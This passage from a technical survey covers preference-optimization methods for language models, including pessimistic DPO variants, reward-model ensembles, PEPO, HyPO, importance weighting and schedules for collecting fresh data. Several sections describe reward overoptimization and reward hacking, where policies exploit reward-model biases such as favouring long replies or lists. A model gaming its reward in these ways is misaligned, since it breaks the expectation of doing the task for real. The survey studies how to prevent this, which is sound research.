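- An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. The share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they had in common with the source text also doubled.
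- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies in the training data, but underestimate it far away, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the list habit does not seem to come from a simple preference among the raters. The models seem to have filled a gap in the data in the same way, and new comparisons of answers with and without lists would probably correct the habit. Preferred summaries, however, were slightly longer than rejected ones. If raters favour length for its own sake, more comparisons from the same raters would repeat the error, so the developer needs different raters or clearer instructions.

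Full ensembles also take a lot of memory and computing time. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Another option is to share one large network among several small scoring layers or low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring layers. But in both designs the ensemble members share the same pretraining, so they lack the diversity that helped most in the T5 experiments.

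### How a worst-case reward becomes a supervised term

DPO has no separate reward model to put in an ensemble. Two groups nevertheless derived a pessimistic version of it at about the same time: Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The starting point is a contest between the policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function r:

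maximise over π the minimum over r of: η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

L(r) is the usual loss on the logged comparisons, and E_base is the average over replies from some baseline, such as the preferred replies in the data. The adversary chooses a reward that makes the policy score poorly relative to the baseline, but L(r) penalizes it for contradicting the comparisons. Lowering a reply's reward raises this loss only slightly if the reply was rarely compared and much more if it was well tested, so there is no need to calculate a confidence width.

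Training against an adversary is awkward, so both papers swap the order and find the best policy for each reward function first. That policy, π_r, has the familiar exponential form, and its reward minus its KL penalty equals β · log Z. The DPO identity, r = β · log(π_r/π_ref) + β · log Z, then gives

β · log Z − E_base[r] = −β · E_base[log(π_r/π_ref)]

The reference model is fixed, so the only part left to train is the log-probability of the baseline replies:

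loss = DPO loss − η · β · E_base[log π(reply)]

The added term penalises any implicit reward under which the best policy would score far above the baseline, because the data may not support such large gains. If the baseline is the preferred replies, the term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. Cen and colleagues note that if the baseline is the reference model, the term becomes the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference model, averaged over the reference model's replies instead of the policy's.

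The supervised term directly affects the probability of unseen replies, which DPO leaves undetermined. In the earlier example, DPO gave policy B a lower loss than policy A, although B put 93% of its probability on replies that nobody had compared. The supervised term reverses this ranking when its weight, η · β, exceeds about 0.02. Liu and colleagues used an η of only 0.005, but the log-probability of a long reply can fall by tens of units in training, so even a small weight can matter.

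The method was compared with plain DPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, with the same settings for both losses. It kept the models' log-probabilities for preferred replies notably higher than DPO did. The gains in quality were smaller.

| Test | Model | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, judged by GPT-4 | Zephyr beta | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Direct comparison, judged by GPT-4 | Zephyr Gemma | 46.0% | 54.0% |
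| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Zephyr beta | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Zephyr Gemma | 15.36% | 15.51% |

Each direct comparison used 150 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points and either result alone could be due to chance. But all the differences are in the same direction, including those on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

Cen and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models and Flan-T5-XL on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pairing each question's correct answer with each of its wrong ones. Their method performed consistently well against DPO and IPO and avoided overoptimisation. The answer key is reliable, so the experiment does not test the method against biased judgements.

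### The dispute over convexity

Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover a good policy, but their proof for the practical loss relies on swapping the order of maximization and minimization. Huang and colleagues object that this swap requires a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy.

Suppose the comparisons can't distinguish two reward functions, one that gives reply A a reward of 1 and reply B a reward of 0, and another that does the reverse. A truly cautious policy gives each reply half the time and earns 0.5 on average whichever function is true. After the swap, training picks one of the two functions and then the best policy for it, say always giving A when β is small. If the other function is the true one, that policy earns 0.

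The problem disappears if the family of reward functions also contains the average of the two, which gives both replies 0.5. No policy does better than an even split under this average, so the adversary chooses it and the reference model's even split stays in place. The family of linear reward functions contains such averages, because the average of two linear functions is also linear. In DPO, each reward function is the log-probability ratio of a language model. Averaging two of them corresponds to multiplying the two models' reply probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling, and generally no setting of the network's weights reproduces the result exactly.

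It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A large network may come close to the average, but the supervised term did not prevent DPO from failing in Huang and colleagues' harder case. Cen and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear rewards. Barla and colleagues point out that it also depends on how well the data cover the policy that training produces, so covering one good policy is not enough.

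### Learning from a family of reward models

Another approach brings a separate reward model back but keeps DPO's simple training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy so that the gap in its implicit reward between two replies matches the gap in the reward model's scores:

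loss = (r(a) − r(b) − β · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β · log(π(b)/π_ref(b)))²

Like IPO, distillation gives the policy's implicit reward gap a finite target, but it sets a separate target for each pair. If the reward model scores response *a* one point above response *b*, the target is 1.

The reward model may be wrong, so the method can also use a family of reward models, in the hope that at least one is a reasonable guide. If the baseline is the reference model, the algebra behind the supervised term gives π_r, the best policy for reward function r, a pessimistic score of β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The worst case is the reward function with the smallest score, whose best policy departs least from the reference model. Fisch and colleagues report that distilling from a family makes the policy more robust to shifts in the preference labels. A family can protect against a bias such as favouring length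 only if at least one of its members lacks that bias.

### When good replies look bad

Pessimism guards against overrating poor replies, an error that Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, call Type I reward hacking. They also identify a second type, in which a good reply looks bad by chance. Under Bradley-Terry, a reply that is one point better than its rival loses 27% of single comparisons. If the log contains only one comparison between them and the better reply loses it, DPO lowers that reply's probability, and subtracting a confidence width lowers its score further.

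Their method, POWER-DL, treats the two types separately. For Type I, it combines a worst-case reward with a weighted form of entropy, and it has a performance guarantee relative to the best policy that the data cover. For Type II, it gradually changes the recorded labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs influence the policy less and less. POWER-DL outscored DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Both types of error come from chance in a limited log. Consistently wrong labels would not look untrustworthy, because they agree with one another.

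### An ensemble of DPO policies

χPO needs a reference model that matches the log, and the supervised term needs a baseline that the log covers well. The 2026 method of Barla and colleagues, called PEPO, needs neither, and estimates uncertainty from disagreement among policies. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each with a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate a reply, it gives each candidate the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns, apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, and then rescales.

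Suppose one policy gives three replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. The minimums are 50%, 5% and 10%, which rescale to 77%, 8% and 15%. The second and third replies were each much more likely under one policy than the other, and their final probabilities are close to the lower of the two.

Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible text, but a program can sample from the result without doing so. It draws a reply from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that reply, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. In the example, the program keeps 65% of draws, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

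The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover one good policy and does not require knowing who wrote the replies. However, it applies only to a finite table of prompts and replies, with no generalisation between them, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible replies. The formula also requires many policies, such as 59 for a single prompt with 1,000 possible replies at 95% confidence.

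In the experiments, two or three policies were enough to stop the win rate from falling during training. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each policy had less data. The large-scale tests combined the policies one token at a time, which is faster than sampling whole replies but only approximates the method in the proof. The results are therefore good evidence that the ensemble helps, but not that the theory correctly explains why.

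Each part of the data contains different random errors, so policies trained on different parts should disagree where those errors have affected one of them. But the same raters judged every part, and every adapter is built on the same pretrained model, so the policies will tend to agree where the raters share a bias.

### Robust DPO

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, return to an explicit confidence width and apply it to a finished DPO policy. For each prompt, they treat the replies as points in a network, with the number of comparisons between two replies as the strength of the link. A weakly connected reply gets a large width κ. The robust policy is then

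π_robust(reply) ∝ π_DPO(reply) · exp(−κ(reply)/β)

No retraining is necessary. At β = 0.1, the earlier widths of 0.1 for reply A and 0.5 for reply C give factors of 0.37 and 0.007, so C becomes about 55 times less likely relative to A.

In a small grid world with safe and risky actions, the method earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. Applying it to text is harder because a typical log has only one pair of replies per prompt, so no comparison links that pair to any other possible reply. Ahmed and colleagues replaced the width with a prompt ambiguity score in their language-model test. The score is based on the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected replies.

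The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranked 58% of preference pairs correctly both before and after the change. The 95% confidence interval for the original model was 48% to 67%, so its accuracy was not clearly better than chance. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected replies rose from 21.97 to 23.05, but a larger gap does not show that new replies are better. If the score is the same for every reply to a prompt, as the description suggests, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so it can't make the model more cautious about any particular reply. The grid-world result supports the method where the same few actions recur many times, but the language-model test adds little evidence that it works for text.

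## Deciding when to collect fresh data

Penalties and cautious rewards limit the harm from errors in the log, but unlike fresh data, they can't add evidence. A developer can train once on the log, refresh the data in rounds, or train online, generating and scoring new replies before every update. These options differ in the number of updates between refreshes. Iterative DPO usually makes a full pass over the data before the policy generates new replies, while semi-online DPO may refresh every five, ten or a hundred updates.

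### Why online training can use narrower data

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and online RLHF need different coverage, even when both learn from the same comparisons. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a reply's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model, which they assume generated the logged replies.

Their counterexample for DPO has three replies, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the other two. With β = 0.1, each of those has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its probability under the best policy. The remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third reply, which nobody has judged, and this makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

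A real language model gives every reply some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference model gave the third reply one time in a billion, that reply would add only about 1.7 to the divergence. But after a tiny error on the logged replies, the policy would still give an unjudged reply almost one time in ten.

Online RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded:

1. Assume that every score lies between −R and R. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, which has this effect.
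2. The reference model has a KL divergence of 0 and an average score of at least −R. The trained policy maximises score minus β times KL divergence, so it does at least as well.
3. The trained policy's average score is at most R, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β.
4. The data therefore need to cover only policies within that distance. If C is the largest probability ratio among them and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on logged replies, the shortfall is at most proportional to C · √ε.

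DPO has a similar bound, but C must cover every policy the network could represent. The first step of the argument fails because DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit.

The online requirement is still strict. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a reply to become e^20, or almost 500 million, times as likely. A pessimistic method needs coverage of only one good policy, but Song and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for a method that uses a KL penalty.

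Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO:

loss = DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the current policy generates replies that no one has to judge, and their log ratios give an estimate of the KL divergence. In the earlier example of unseen probability, the new penalty reverses DPO's ranking of policy B above policy A once λ exceeds about 0.08.

| Model and test | DPO | HyPO |
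|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Reddit summaries, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Llama 3 scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before training, so HyPO prevented a decline but did not improve the score. On summaries, HyPO still won less often than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one, but their theory does not cover this possibility.

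### What the 2024 experiments ruled out

Online RLHF learns its reward from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so its advantage is not obvious. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using T5 policies of 770 million parameters and an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They applied IPO's loss both online and offline to four data sets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

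| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Logged replies are too poor | Train on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies rank replies badly | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of new replies | Offline policies ranked logged pairs better but wrote worse replies |
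| The contrastive loss is at fault | Fine-tune only on the preferred reply | The gap remained, except on chat |
| The policies are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffled-data result seems to conflict with the coverage explanation, since the shuffled pairs cover everything the online policy wrote. But a policy trained on those pairs in a different order may learn to write different replies. If it starts producing a bad reply that the online policy never wrote, the saved pairs might not correct it. In online training, that reply would soon be sampled and scored. The experiment did not test this interpretation. The explanation also depends on the loss, because the shuffled data did about as well as online training when the policy was fine-tuned on preferred replies.

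Tang and colleagues found that a small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests the data doesn't need to be perfectly fresh. They also found that offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when fresh samples help. In one task, the reward favoured very short replies, which the reference model seldom wrote, and sampling more often from the current policy gave better results. In another, the reward favoured replies of average length, and the sampling frequency hardly mattered. Fresh samples therefore help most when the reference model rarely produces the best replies.

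The same condition determined how much a negative gradient helped, meaning a loss that lowers the probability of bad replies. DPO has a negative gradient, while fine-tuning on preferred replies does not. DPO did much better than fine-tuning when the target was short replies, but the two tied when the target was replies of average length. Online DPO, which combines fresh samples with a negative gradient, did best on the short-reply task.

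The pattern held at a larger scale. With Pythia 1.4B on a general assistant task, training on fresher samples led to a higher gold reward. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, DPO produced much larger gains than fine-tuning on preferred replies. Tajwar and colleagues also found that reusing each sample for up to eight updates did not hurt PPO.

### Refreshing every few updates

Later experiments compare intermediate schedules directly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on WildChat prompts. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst of several replies to each WildChat prompt. The offline runs used replies from the starting model, which avoided the extra mismatch of using another model's logs. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks in the table.

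| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
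| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's gain on MATH500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Collecting fresh replies every 100 updates worked as well as collecting them at every update on mathematics, but it was too unstable on chat. The chat run had only 1,000 prompts and went through them all every 32 updates, so it trained on the same replies about three times before collecting new ones.

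Refreshing the data less often also saves time, because the policy can generate all the replies for the next interval in parallel and the training machines don't have to wait for each batch.

### Reasoning training on stale answers

Reasoning experiments in 2026 extended the interval between data collections to a thousand updates or more. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, compared standard GRPO, which here generated new answers every four updates, with training in four large rounds. Every run made 4,096 updates. Switching to four rounds without otherwise changing GRPO lowered accuracy, but their modified version, μ-GRPO, recovered most or all of the loss. The scores are average percentages across five mathematics tests.

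| Model | GRPO, 1,024 refreshes | GRPO, four rounds | μ-GRPO, four rounds | Hours, standard GRPO | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

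Standard GRPO stops learning from a token once training has moved its probability by more than about 20%. When the answers come from an older policy, this rule discards more and more tokens, and progress stalls. If the limit is relaxed, the model improves quickly at first and then collapses, which Tian and colleagues traced to wrong answers. For example, a token in a wrong answer might have had a probability of 30% under the old policy but only 0.002% under the current one. The tokens after it may still have ordinary probabilities, so training keeps lowering them, even though the current policy would almost never reach that point in the text. μ-GRPO relaxes the limit but skips any wrong answer that contains a token whose probability has fallen more than 10,000-fold.

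Tian and colleagues also varied the number of rounds for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Eight rounds gave 47.3%, four gave 48.0%, two gave 46.1% and one gave 45.7%. The single round, which amounts to offline training on the starting model's own answers, came within 1.6 points of the run with 1,024 refreshes. They chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the test sets, so these figures may not reflect later declines.

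Other results are less favourable to stale data. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fell under every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. μ-GRPO also fell short of standard GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data made GRPO less stable and reduced the variety of its output faster. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that reusing a batch for two to eight updates required both clipping and a correction for changes in which parts of the network handle each token.

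The schedule for collecting fresh data depends on the loss as well as the data, because a loss designed for old data can tolerate more delay. Ritter, Oertell and Guo (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, trained with delays of more than 400 updates. Their method beat GRPO with importance sampling on competition mathematics and matched a public coding model, DeepCoder, with a third as many generated answers.

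### Importance weighting as a partial substitute

Importance weights can make logged pairs count as if the current policy had written them. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* applies this to DPO and IPO. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) · π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)

and caps the result. Without the cap, the weighted loss equals that of online DPO on average, provided that the reference model wrote the pairs and could give every reply the policy gives.

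In the earlier example, the weight is 0.83 under policy A. Under policy B, where both compared replies have lost most of their probability, it is 0.017, so the pair has almost no influence. Weighting therefore slows training as probability leaves the logged replies, an effect similar to early stopping. But it can't show whether the replies that gained probability are good.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B. On Reddit summaries with a gold reward model and β = 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version of DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence. A cap of about 2.7 worked best, since a lower cap restricted learning and a much higher one let a few pairs dominate training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 chose the weighted version's replies over the dataset's preferred replies 74.0%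 of the time, against 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, χPO scored 6.85%, weighted DPO 6.33% and DPO 5.81%.

As with other importance weights, long replies limit how much change in the policy these weights can correct for. Once the policy has moved well away from the reference model, further progress requires collecting new replies.

### The reward model stays offline

Fresh replies come from the current policy, but a reward model that hasn't been updated still relies on people's judgements of older replies. Tajwar and colleagues therefore classify online preference training as a form of offline reinforcement learning.

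Fresh replies correct a policy's errors only where the reward model scores those replies accurately. The reward model will probably give gibberish a low score, but if it overrates long lists, training on newly sampled lists will teach the policy to write more of them.

Tang and colleagues found that online training beat offline training but also overoptimised, and that the accuracy of its preference model fell as the policy moved away from the original data. In the semi-online experiments, replies to chat prompts grew longer because the reward model scored longer replies higher. Online training on chat alone also lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a drop the chat reward did not reflect.

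A program that checks answers is as accurate on new solutions as on old ones, which may be part of the reason a few rounds of new answers help so much in mathematics. In open-ended chat, a reward model can be less accurate on new replies, so a developer who refreshes the replies should also test the reward model on them and collect new judgements when its accuracy drops.

### Choosing a schedule

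The cost of judgements usually limits how often fresh data can be collected. The semi-online chat experiment ran for 1,500 updates with about 31 prompts each, so it would have needed about 47,000 comparisons if people had judged one pair per prompt. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, with a reward model scoring replies between rounds, would cost less than a tenth as much. When that is still too expensive, HyPO can use fresh replies without any judgements.

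When a program can score replies, computing time matters more. It is reasonable to start with a few large rounds of data collection, then refresh the data more often if accuracy on held-out problems stalls. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) points out that offline data also help during development, because a team can reuse one set of answers to compare losses and learning rates, whereas each online trial has to generate its own.

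Paid raters can judge single replies before release, so it is sometimes possible to collect fresh data without exposing users to an untested policy. But only real users can supply outcomes such as a sale or a medical result. When training depends on these outcomes, it makes sense to train offline first, test the policy with raters or a simulator, and then release it to a small share of users. The next round of training can use their conversations, recorded with the probability of each reply.

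Long tasks make it harder both to reuse old data and to collect new data, because old records lose relevance sooner and each new attempt takes longer. If software can reset the task, generating attempts while training continues avoids much of the waiting. When Tian and colleagues tested this, letting the trainer use older answers cut its idle time from 24.2% to 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) keeps its data fresher by updating the generating model's weights while the model is still producing an answer.

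Before collecting new data, a developer can check how often the starting model already produces good replies. If people find several excellent replies among 16 samples, offline training may be enough. If the best replies are rare or absent, Tajwar and colleagues' results favour fresh samples. A low effective sample size is another warning sign, as is a win rate that falls while preferred replies lose probability. If the reward model still ranks the current policy's replies correctly, new replies with automatic scores may be enough; otherwise, people need to judge some of those replies before training continues.
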